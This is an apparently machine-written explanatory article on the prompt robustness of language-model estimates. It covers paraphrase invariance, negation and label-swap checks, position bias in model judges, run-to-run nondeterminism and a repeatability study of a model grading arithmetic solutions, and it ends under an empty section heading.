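# Prompt robustness of language-model estimates: paraphrase invariance, framing neutrality and label-swap symmetry

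## What it means for an estimate to survive rewording

Prompt robustness is the degree to which a language model's answer depends on a question's meaning rather than its wording. It matters wherever people use a model to produce an *estimate*, which here means a probability, a number, a rating or a verdict. Forecasters ask models for the chance of an event, and researchers ask one model to grade another's work. They often have to act on an estimate when nobody knows the *ground truth*, or correct answer, but they can still ask the same question in other words and check whether the estimate changes.

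Suppose two construction projects, X and Y, are under way and cannot finish at the same time. Someone asks a model how likely X is to finish before Y, and it answers 0.70. The questioner then asks five altered versions of the question, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

| Change | Altered version | Answer of a robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "What is the probability that X reaches completion earlier than Y?" | 0.70 |
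| Irrelevant detail | The original question plus a sentence on the colour of the site fences | 0.70 |
| Reformatting | The same facts as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph | 0.70 |
| Framing as failure | "How likely is X to fail to finish before Y?" | 0.30 |
| Label exchange | "A: Y first. B: X first." in place of "A: X first. B: Y first." | The probability of A drops from 0.70 to 0.30; the probability of X finishing first stays at 0.70 |

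### Staying the same and changing in a known way

Rewording, padding or reformatting a question leaves the event unchanged, so the probability estimate should stay the same. For rewording, this property is called *paraphrase invariance*. If a model gives a probability of p that X finishes first, it should give 1 − p when the question is negated, because the two probabilities must add up to one. On the *log-odds* scale, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a probability of one half is zero and negation reverses the sign, so 0.70 is about +0.85 and 0.30 is about −0.85.

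A model's answer should also change when the labels on two options are swapped. A and B are *option labels*, arbitrary codes that carry no information. A model has *label-swap symmetry* if swapping them changes the label it answers with but not the option it prefers. A model that answers "A" under both labellings fails, but a check that only tested whether the outputs matched would pass it.

Whether an estimate should change when a prompt is reframed depends on which part of the prompt is edited. If the question asks about failure instead of success, it asks about a different event, so an estimate of 0.70 must become its complement, 0.30. *Framing neutrality* means that if the question stays the same and the evidence is only redescribed, the estimate and any recommendation based on it should also stay the same. For example, the estimate should stay at 0.70 when "X has met seven of its ten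 deadlines" is reworded as "X has missed three of its ten deadlines."

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave the two requirements their usual names in language processing. An invariance test applies an edit that should leave the output unchanged, and a directional expectation test applies one that should move it in a certain direction. Their directional tests were fairly loose. One checked that adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline did not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The p-to-1 − p rule is stricter because it fixes the new value exactly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave a general form that covers both. If a set of inputs satisfies some relation P, then the correct answers, whatever they are, must satisfy a relation Q, and a model is consistent if its outputs also satisfy Q.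 For the p-to-1 − p rule, P is "the second question negates the first" and Q is "the two probabilities sum to one".

All of this depends on P. If a reader could take "fail to finish before Y" to cover only the case where X is abandoned, the two questions are not complements and 0.30 is no longer the required answer. The colour of a fence can safely be treated as irrelevant, but the contractor's name may matter. The projects' names are *identity labels* and may also carry real information about who tends to finish on time, so swapping them can properly change the estimate in a way that swapping A and B cannot.

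### Three ways to get an estimate

The simplest way to get an estimate from a model is to ask for a number and take the one it writes. A second method is to read the probabilities the model computes for its next token, the word or word-piece it is about to produce. If the model is asked for a single letter and assigns 0.63 to "A" and 0.27 to "B", with the rest on other tokens, the estimate for A is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. A third method is to sample, which means asking the question many times with some randomness switched on and counting how often each answer comes back. With 20 samples and a long-run frequency of 0.70, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 0.10, so sampling is imprecise unless there are many samples.

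If the model answers with one letter and no reasoning, sampled frequencies should converge on the token probabilities only at temperature 1. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier token. With two options, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T, so a model that gives A a token probability of 0.60 will choose A 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.2.

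Stated numbers come from a different process, and they cluster on a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that the model Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values across a whole dataset of film-review sentences, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Much of this clustering is on round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that when models stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five received 92% to 94% of the probability on the leading candidate tokens, compared with less than 70% on a scale from 0 to 20. In a robustness test, clustering can hide a real shift, because 71 and 74 might both come out as 70, or inflate a trivial one that tips the answer from 70 to 75.

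How uncertain a model looks can depend on how its estimate is elicited. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had models write out a full distribution over 300 airports to which a traveller might fly. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, a single reply from Llama-3.3-70B spread its probability over 19 destinations. They ran the models at temperature 0.2. If they had instead sampled single choices at that temperature, with one token for each airport, an airport with 1.5 times the token probability of another would have come up about 7.6 times as often, and many of the less likely destinations might never have appeared.

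It would be convenient if token probabilities were the true estimate and stated numbers a distorted copy. The evidence doesn't support that. On a small dataset of animals, *Depth or Description?* (2026) reports that models asked for percentages wrote exactly 0 or 100 on 89% to 99% of requests, which looks like a clear case against stated numbers; but the token probabilities of one of the models tested, Gemma, were nearly as extreme, with 95% of them below 0.01 or above 0.99. Token probabilities also depend on whatever text comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the prompt in front of it. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average token score of the same answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. (The answers were short texts,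 and the score was the geometric mean of their token probabilities.)

In earlier work on multiple-choice questions, *My Answer is C* (2024) similarly found that first-token probabilities often did not match the answer the model went on to write, and were more sensitive to the format of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found the written answers more robust. A finding that a model is not robust therefore always depends partly on how the estimate was read from the model.

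Many current models allow little choice of method. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the frontier model Astra returns an error when asked for token probabilities, which leaves only stated numbers and sampling. Models that reason before they answer have no well-defined answer probability until they commit to an answer, and by then the probability has saturated. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore cuts the reasoning off at 90% of its length and reads the probability there. That probability still depends on the reasoning the model has just written, and *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) warns against treating such a reading as the uncertainty the model had before it reasoned.

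*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether different ways of asking for an estimate all measure the same underlying one, with varying accuracy. It put 16 prompts to each model on each of 500 cases per domain, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. It then tried to predict the answers to some prompts from the answers to others, using a single hidden number per case. This worked well for highly capable models, where the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time and stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number. It worked much less well for weaker models. This is decent evidence that the probability a strong model states reflects a stable underlying estimate, at least for yes-or-no questions like the ones tested.

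### Instability and bias

An estimate can fail to survive rewording in two ways, which need different remedies. Suppose a model's answer to the project question would be 0.60 if the wording had no effect. An unstable model might return 0.48, 0.72, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.59 for five rewordings. These answers range over 0.24, but their mean is 0.60. A second model might consistently favor whichever option is labeled A. If X is labeled A in every version, it might return 0.69, 0.71, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.68. These answers range over only 0.04, but their mean is 0.70. If robustness were measured by spread alone, the second model would seem more robust.

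Averaging over more rewordings reduces the first model's error but not the second's. If each answer has a random error with standard deviation s and a constant pull b, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the mean of n independent answers is √(b² + s²/n). With s = 0.08 and b = 0.10, that is 0.128 for one answer, 0.108 for four and 0.1003 for a hundred, when almost all the remaining error comes from the constant pull.

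Swapping the labels and averaging the two estimates removes the pull toward option A. The model gives X 0.70 when it is option A and about 0.50 when it is option B. The mean, 0.60, is the *swap-averaged estimate*. The pull cancels because it raises the estimate for X under one labeling and lowers it under the other. Averaging would not remove a pull toward X itself, such as a bias toward the project with the more famous name.

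Smolin and Wilder's model expresses the same distinction for yes-or-no answers. The log-odds of a "yes" to a given prompt equal a + b × (log-odds of the hidden belief), with a and b specific to that prompt (this b is a slope, unrelated to the pull above). When b is small, the answers depend only weakly on the belief and look noisy. When a is positive, the language model says "yes" too readily. For example, with a = 1, a language model whose belief is exactly one half says "yes" 73% of the time. Such a shift is a bias unless the prompt calls for it, for instance by instructing the language model to act only above a certain threshold.

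Such systematic biases do occur in practice. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models, with up to 32 billion parameters, questions such as which of two rivers is longer, in both orders and with both "highest" and "lowest" wordings. The models' choices often contradicted the lengths they gave when asked directly, and choosing by those lengths would have been more accurate. Order of mention was the strongest of the surface cues for every model. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Averaging over a hundred prompts would not have removed this bias if every prompt named the same river first.

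The pull in the project example is a *decision-relative bias*, meaning that it favours one side of a particular choice. This differs from inaccuracy. If X's real chance of finishing first were 0.70, the model that favours label A would be right by luck, and would be off by 0.20 if the options were listed in the other order. How much the bias matters also depends on the decision. A manager who will back X at anything above 0.55 makes the same choice at 0.60 and 0.70, but one who requires 0.65 doesn't. For this reason, researchers often report a *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the categorical answer changes, alongside the average shift in the number. They also need a *noise floor*, the amount by which answers vary when nothing relevant has changed, to tell whether a difference of 0.05 between two wordings is due to the wording.

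### Where the tests come from

Survey researchers ran into these problems decades before language models existed. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked a random half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. According to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would "not allow" such speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser took up this split-ballot method in the 1970s and published their experiments in a 1981 book. In one experiment, summarised in Kalton and Schuman's *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982), some people were asked whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and others whether they agreed with the exact reversal. In the first group 59.6% agreed with the statement, but in the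 second only 43.2% disagreed with the reversal. The two figures should have matched if the form of the question had no effect.

"Forbid" is a harsher word than "not allow", so part of Rugg's gap may come from a real difference in meaning. Kalton and Schuman also point out that comparing two forms of an opinion question shows whether the answers are consistent, but usually not which form is better. The comparison is easier with language models, because a model in a fresh conversation has no access to the first question, so each question can serve as its own control. Survey respondents remember the first question, so researchers have to compare two groups of people.

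The idea of framing neutrality comes from psychology. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) told students about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When a second group saw the same options described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain one. They compared a change of frame to a change of vantage point, which should not affect which of two mountains looks taller.

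The third source is software engineering, where testers often cannot know a program's correct output. This is called the oracle problem. In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed *metamorphic testing*, which checks relations between outputs instead. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of a large number still knows that the number and its negative must have the same square. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes how Terragni's group applied this method to language models. They collected 191 such relations from the literature, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on three models of the GPT-4 generation. The models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. But when the group examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In the rest, the edit to the input had changed its meaning, or the two outputs differed but were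 both acceptable. If those 937 are typical, the true failure rate was closer to 11%.

Equivalence between inputs can be clearer outside language. Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. They used positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect either side's chances. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the engine's evaluation still changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 positions. A beginner can see that the two boards are equivalent, even though no human could say which evaluation was better.

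## What two conflicting answers prove when the truth is unknown

Suppose the questioner swaps the labels on the two construction projects. The model puts the chance of X finishing first at 0.70 when X is option A and at 0.45 when X is option B. Nobody knows the right figure, but the two answers can't both be right. From the gap between them alone, we can calculate the minimum error and how much of the error averaging would remove, and check whether the labelling could change a decision.

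### How wrong at least one answer must be

Suppose two rewordings of a question give estimates of 0.70 and 0.45, and call the correct value t. The distances from t to the two estimates add up to at least 0.25, so at least one estimate is wrong by 0.125 or more. In general, if two estimates differ by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more. Both errors equal d/2 only if t is exactly halfway between the estimates. If t were 0.10, the errors would be 0.60 and 0.35, so d/2 is only the minimum size of the larger error, which can be much bigger. With ten rewordings, d is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates.

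For a forecast, t can stand for the outcome (0 or 1) or for the probability that the available evidence best supports. The bound holds either way but is more useful in the second sense, because even a reasonable forecast of 0.70 misses the outcome by 0.30 or 0.70, and that miss is not a fault in the forecast.

Negating the question gives a similar bound. The correct probabilities of E and not-E sum to one, so if a model's two answers sum to 1 + r, its signed errors sum to r and at least one answer is wrong by |r|/2 or more. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that puts 0.5 on Trump being elected president and 0.7 on someone else being elected. Here r is 0.2, so at least one answer is off by 0.10 or more. Subtracting the second answer from one turns this into the paraphrase case, with 0.5 and 0.3 as two estimates of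 the same probability. If exactly one of k possible outcomes must happen, the same reasoning gives a bound of |r|/k.

Some relations between questions determine only the order of the answers. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so surviving must be at least as likely as winning. If a model gives a probability of 0.50 for winning and 0.40 for surviving, at least one estimate is wrong by 0.05 or more.

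All of these bounds hold whatever made the answers differ, even if it was only chance. An election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and Paleka and colleagues don't consider that a reason to discard the model. The bound for that pair is an error of at least 0.01.

### Splitting a label swap into an average and a residual

Let p1 be the estimate for X when X is labelled A, and p2 the estimate for X when X is labelled B. The swap-averaged estimate is m = (p1 + p2)/2 and the *label-swap residual* is h = (p1 − p2)/2, so that p1 = m + h and p2 = m − h. In the example, m is 0.575 and h is 0.125.

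Any two numbers can be written this way, so the split alone proves nothing about labels. But if we assume that the label A raises the estimate by the same amount for whichever option carries it, then h is the label's effect and m is what the model would have answered without it. If the two runs also differed in the order of the options, or if the model's answers vary from run to run, h includes those effects too.

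It's easy to get the signs wrong. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the same split to models that judge which of two responses is better, with verdicts scored from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). A positive score favours whichever response is in slot A, whereas p1 and p2 track the same option in both orders. A preference for a particular response therefore changes sign when the response moves to the other slot, and a preference for slot A doesn't. Say a judge answers "A slightly better" when a response is in slot A and "A much better" when the same response is in slot B. The scores are +1 and +2. Half their difference, (1 − 2)/2, is −0.5, so the judge slightly disfavours that response. Half their sum is 1.5, which is the judge's pull towards slot A. With p1 and p2, the half-sum gives the preference and the half-difference gives the pull. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing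 Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, warns about the equivalent mistake with yes-or-no questions: anyone who pairs "yes, I approve" with "yes, I oppose" will count the model's opinion as bias.

### The part of the error that needs no ground truth

The errors of the two answers are p1 − t = (m − t) + h and p2 − t = (m − t) − h. When both are squared and averaged, the terms +2(m − t)h and −2(m − t)h cancel, leaving

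½[(p1 − t)² + (p2 − t)²] = (m − t)² + h².

The left side is the expected squared error from picking one of the two labellings by coin toss. On the right, (m − t)² depends on the truth, but h² depends only on the two answers, so anyone can calculate that part of the error now, even for an event decades away.

In the example, h² is 0.015625. If X finishes first, the two answers have a mean squared error of 0.19625, compared with 0.180625 for their average. If Y finishes first, the figures are 0.34625 and 0.330625. Averaging reduces the mean squared error by h² in both cases. The disagreement between the answers may reveal little of their error, since h² is 8% of the total if X finishes first and under 5% if Y does.

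This is the two-answer case of an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 for groups of neural networks. For n answers, h² becomes their variance around their mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often cite the identity to explain why all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and the ordinary mean. The identity also shows only that the average has a lower squared error than the two answers have on average, so one of them may still be better. If t were 0.70, the first answer would be exactly right and averaging would introduce an error of 0.125, but nobody would know to keep the first answer.

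### The same split in log-odds

A label that adds 0.10 to an estimate of 0.60 can't also add 0.10 to an estimate of 0.98, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Researchers therefore often assume that such an effect is constant in log-odds, which have no upper limit. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) model a judge's log-odds of preferring response A to response B as its underlying preference, plus a constant if A comes first or minus the same constant if A comes second.

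M is the average of the two log-odds, and H is half their difference. An estimate of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85 and one of 0.45 has log-odds of −0.20, so M is about 0.32 and H is about 0.52. M converts back to a probability of 0.580, close to 0.575, the average of the two estimates.

The two averages can be much further apart when the pull is strong. For example, a model might give X a probability of 0.62 without any pull, but choose option A 90% of the time between equally good options. It would then give X about 0.94 when X is labelled A and 0.15 when X is labelled B. Averaging the log-odds recovers 0.62, but averaging the probabilities gives 0.54, which still favours X but loses most of the preference's strength. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for nearly equal options, averaging the probabilities shrinks the log-odds by a factor of 1 − D², where D is the difference between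 the model's chances of choosing the first and the second of two equally good options. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. The loss was usually smaller in the paper's data on real judges. The median judge kept 93% of its sensitivity to quality after swapping and averaging, although Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%.

Averaging log-odds works badly when a probability is near 0 or 1. If a model answers 1.00 under one labelling and 0.30 under the other, the first log-odds is infinite, so the analyst has to cap the probability. Capping it at 0.9999 gives an averaged estimate of 0.985, and capping it at 0.99 gives 0.87, while the plain average of the probabilities is 0.65. The plain average is probably the safer choice for stated probabilities, which are often exactly 0% or 100%.

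The two averages also suit different ways of scoring forecasts. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the work of Wood and colleagues the average that goes with it is a normalised geometric mean, which for two outcomes amounts to averaging the log-odds. Again part of the loss doesn't depend on the outcome. It equals −ln[√(p1p2) + √((1 − p1)(1 − p2))], or 0.033 in the example. (Twice this quantity is the guaranteed betting profit with which Paleka and colleagues score contradictory forecasts.)

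In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a model read partly finished arithmetic solutions and judge whether each would end in the correct answer. The model replied with A or B, and they asked every question twice, swapping which letter meant "correct". Over 1,496 pairs, the median residual was 0.31, and 5% of the residuals exceeded 1.31 in size. On a question where the model is otherwise undecided, a residual of 0.31 puts the two answers about 16 percentage points apart (0.58 and 0.42), and a residual of 1.31 puts them about 58 points apart.

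The pull also depended on the content. In an earlier set of 136 pairs, its median was +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones. A pull that varies between questions still cancels in the average if it is equally strong under both labellings of the same question. Otherwise, some of it remains. Suppose the model's log-odds would be 0.30 without the pull, and the label adds 0.80 when X is option A but subtracts only 0.40 when X is option B. The two answers are then 1.10 and −0.10, and their average is 0.50, which still includes 0.20 of label pull. Zhu and Zhang accordingly claim only that the swap removes the first-order part of the bias.

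### When the labelling decides the choice

Someone who picks the project more likely to finish first will pick X if its log-odds are positive. These log-odds are M + H under one labelling and M − H under the other, so they have opposite signs exactly when H is larger than M in absolute value. In the example, 0.52 is larger than 0.32, so the choice flips. The model gives X a probability of 0.70 under one labelling, which favours X, and 0.45 under the other, which favours Y.

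Many decisions have a threshold other than 0.5. If wrongly backing X is three times as bad as wrongly backing Y, it makes sense to back X only when its probability is above 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. For a threshold c with log-odds C, the choice depends on the labelling when |H| > |M − C|.

| Threshold for backing X | Its log-odds | Distance from M = 0.32 | Choice when X is A | Choice when X is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
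| 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.73 | X | X |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.32 | X | Y |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 | X | Y |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.78 | Y | Y |

For a single question, the formula only restates that the threshold lies between the two answers, but it is more useful for predicting flips across many questions. At a threshold of one half, a residual of 0.31 changes the choice only when the swap-averaged estimate is between 0.42 and 0.58, while a residual of 1.31 changes it between 0.21 and 0.79. The same label pull will therefore produce many flips on close questions and almost none on easy ones, which makes flip rates from different question sets hard to compare.

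A flip proves more than the earlier bounds do. With two options and a fixed threshold, one choice is right and the other is wrong (leaving aside exact ties), so on every flipped question exactly one labelling leads to the wrong choice. If the flip rate is f, a user who runs one randomly chosen labelling will, on average, choose wrongly on at least f/2 of the questions. A flip rate of 20% means an expected error rate of at least 10%, and errors on the questions that didn't flip may add to it.

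### From one residual to a bias

A residual of 0.125 on one question might reflect a steady preference for A, or the model might have given 0.70 and 0.45 by chance. The signs of the residuals across many questions can help distinguish these explanations. Positive and negative residuals should be about equally common if the model favours neither label, whereas most will be positive if it favours A. This test works only if the sign's meaning is fixed in advance, with p1 always the estimate for the option labelled A. Subtracting the smaller answer from the larger on each question would show an apparent bias towards A even if there were none.

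A steady sign of this kind is evidence of a decision-relative bias, a term that describes the model's lean without explaining it. The practical harm depends on how people assign the labels. If a company's form always lists "approve" as option A, a bias towards A favours approval. If the form assigns labels at random, the bias favours neither answer overall, but some applicants still get a different answer because of how the options were labelled.

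*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applied a sign test to two judges on 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first-presented response on 21 of them. A split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on 17, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.458). The test needs random or balanced presentation order, because otherwise the first responses might be better.

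The contrast is sharper in *BayesJudge* (2026), which counted the cases where a judge chose the same position in both orders, so that position alone determined the winner. Claude Haiku 4.5's errors were almost all in one direction, with 794 for the second position and one for the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made far fewer such errors, and they were more evenly split, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first.

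Averaging the residuals with their signs measures the bias but can hide the instability. If half of the residuals are +0.10 and half are −0.10, the mean is zero, while the mean of h² is 0.01, the same as if all were +0.10. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found this problem with pairs of complementary answers, which should sum to one. Signed averages could hide opposing errors, particularly for a Qwen model that could see the evidence. Reporting both means makes sense because the mean of h² equals the squared mean of h plus the variance of h, so together they show how much of the known error is consistent bias.

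More questions make the mean residual more precise, but more calls on the same questions help only up to a point. If residuals vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean of 100 independent questions has a standard error of 0.01, and a mean residual of 0.03 would be fairly convincing. Huang made 1.35 million calls about 20 moral dilemmas but still treated the dilemma as the unit of evidence, and each comparison used at most 18 dilemmas. A hundred near-copies of one question would need the same caution because they are not independent.

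### Errors that symmetry tests cannot detect

A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes checks for paraphrase and negation, as Paleka and colleagues note, because its answers to paraphrases match and its answers to a question and its negation sum to one. But it would be off by almost 0.5 on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Adding a check on three teams, one of which must win, would expose an error, because the model's probabilities would sum to 1.5 and at least one must be wrong by 1/6 or more. A model could still pass that check without any information about the teams, for instance by giving each a one-third chance.

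A preference that follows the content when the order is swapped is harder to detect, because averaging the two orders doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues give an example with two candidate models from different developers and one judge from each developer's family. Both judges rate the candidates as equal, in either order. The candidates may really be equal, or the first may be better by one unit of log-odds while each judge leans towards the second by exactly one unit, one because it favours its own family and the other because it is biased against its own. Both situations produce identical verdicts, so swapping can't distinguish them. A judge from a third family might, since it is related to neither candidate and would choose the first half the time if the two are equal and 73% of the time if the first is better. Huang found that a preference for giving the affirmative verdict can also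 survive a balanced swap of wording and order. Cai and colleagues stress that a judge can still disagree systematically with people after its order effects are gone, so the swap-averaged estimate is at best the model's own view with one distortion removed.

Two answers that agree can also share an error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asked models factual questions, then repeated each question they got wrong 15 more times. Some wrong answers came back with the same meaning every time. On these, a detector that looks for disagreement between samples did about as well as chance, and often worse. It ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one with a probability of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the constant ones. The models were from 2024 and had up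 to 72 billion parameters. The test repeated questions instead of rewording them, and rewording might have exposed a few more errors.

Asking a different model is an obvious remedy. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error, Llama-3.1-70B also repeated it on only 9.6%. This remedy may work less well for forecasts by stronger models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many frontier models made highly correlated forecasts on 113 questions about real events. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro from the best team of five forecasts lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, because the rest of the pool could replace it almost completely. When two forecasters this similar agree, the second adds little evidence that the first is right.

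A contradiction alone doesn't show which answer to reject. Fluri and colleagues found a chess position in which the engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then dropped this to 0% after Black played the move it recommended. The engine might have overrated the original position, recommended a bad move, or misjudged the resulting position. Examining the board settles part of the question, because the move gave White a chance to force checkmate, but there is no comparable way to check two conflicting forecasts for 2050.

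## Asking the identical question again

Exact repetition comes before the other tests because it measures the run-to-run variation that any effect of an edit has to exceed. Suppose a model gives project X a 0.70 chance of finishing first, then 0.65 after a rewording. If four more runs of the original question produce 0.70, 0.64, 0.73 and 0.67, the drop of 0.05 is no evidence that the wording matters. It probably would be evidence if all four runs produced 0.70.

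### Why identical prompts get different answers

Some of the variation comes from random sampling, which is deliberate. At temperature zero, the model always selects the highest-scoring token, so in theory every run is the same.

Setting the temperature to zero may have no effect. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models don't support a temperature setting, but the gateway OpenRouter accepts a request for temperature zero and gives no warning. A fixed random seed doesn't guarantee identical answers either, because it makes the sampling repeatable but doesn't remove variation in the underlying arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

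That variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The last digits of a token's score can therefore depend on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but it can when the top two scores are close, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes.

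In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of these routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

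A model that reasons before giving a number has many chances to diverge between runs, and one different word early on could lead it to a different argument. Estimates read from token probabilities vary too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise is therefore likely to matter most on the uncertain questions people want estimates for.

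The system behind a model's name can also change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights for a given model ID stay fixed, but updates to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a very short prompt to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. Their test can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware. It costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter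 returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them.

Even if temperature zero did make answers repeatable, it could mislead. A shift in the probability of A from 0.51 to 0.49 would reverse every answer, while a shift from 0.95 to 0.55 would change none. *GYROval* (2026) cites Evan Miller's warning that temperature zero can bias an average. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across a set of questions with two possible answers. Its expected accuracy is 2/3 at temperature 1. At temperature zero, it correctly answers every question where that chance is above 1/2 and gets the rest wrong, so its accuracy rises to 3/4.

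### Scores that repeat and rankings that don't

Zhu and Zhang's work on partly finished arithmetic solutions also provides the most thorough test of exact repetition. Before starting, they set thresholds for how repeatable the model's judgments had to be. Two campaigns failed to meet these thresholds, so the main study never ran. Their log contains 52,988 request attempts, but the two decisive results rest on only 31 groups of solutions in the first campaign and 100 replayed requests in the second.

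In the first campaign, Qwen3.7-plus judged four solutions to each of 80 problems at temperature zero. Zhu and Zhang averaged its answers over both labellings because a bias toward one label had spoiled an earlier version. They then repeated a tenth of the measurements. The scores changed little, with a median change of 0.0067 in probability against a limit of 0.03, but the rankings of the four solutions were not stable. The median rank correlation between the first run and the repeat was 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The required correlation was 0.90, and 29 of the 31 groups fell below it.

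Both results can be true because the solutions' scores were close together. The four scores in a group typically spanned 0.0114, less than twice the median change on repetition. In half of the groups, the two closest scores were no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and in 12 of 32 groups at least two were exactly tied.

A simple model shows how the size of the gap matters. If the noise is normal and independent, a median change of 0.0067 between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.007 for each score. Two runs would then disagree about the order of two solutions with these probabilities:

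| True gap between the solutions | Chance that two runs order them differently |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.007 | 36% |
| 0.014 | 14% |
| 0.028 | 0.5% |

The real noise was less regular, with 5% of changes above 0.08. It was probably also smaller for scores near 0 or 1, where many near-ties are likely. Comparing the median gap with the median change may therefore exaggerate the problem for those solutions. The threshold was also strict. With four items and no ties, swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation to 0.80, so a group could pass only if its order repeated exactly.

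The near-ties came mostly from the choice of problems. Only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions, so the rest had no difference in correctness to rank. How much of each solution the model saw also mattered. The median rank correlation was 0 at a quarter, 0.77 at half, 0.50 at three quarters and 0 at the end. Early on, the solutions had barely diverged, and by the end the model could see the answers and gave equally correct solutions almost the same score.

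More sampling would not have fixed the rankings, because averaging reduces noise but can't put tied solutions in order. Zhu and Zhang simulated replacing each score with the average of up to 500 yes-or-no answers, which would have taken 748,000 calls. The median rank correlation rose only to 0.57, and none of 500 simulated runs reached 0.90.

A later test of whether the model could detect real differences used sets of one correct solution and nine with deliberate errors. The model ranked the correct solution above a given wrong one 76% of the time when the error changed the answer by less than 0.1%, and 90% or more when it changed the answer by at least 10%. But much of that rise occurred because the size ranges contained different kinds of error. Within four of the five kinds, larger errors were no easier to detect.

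### One set of replays, three agreement rates

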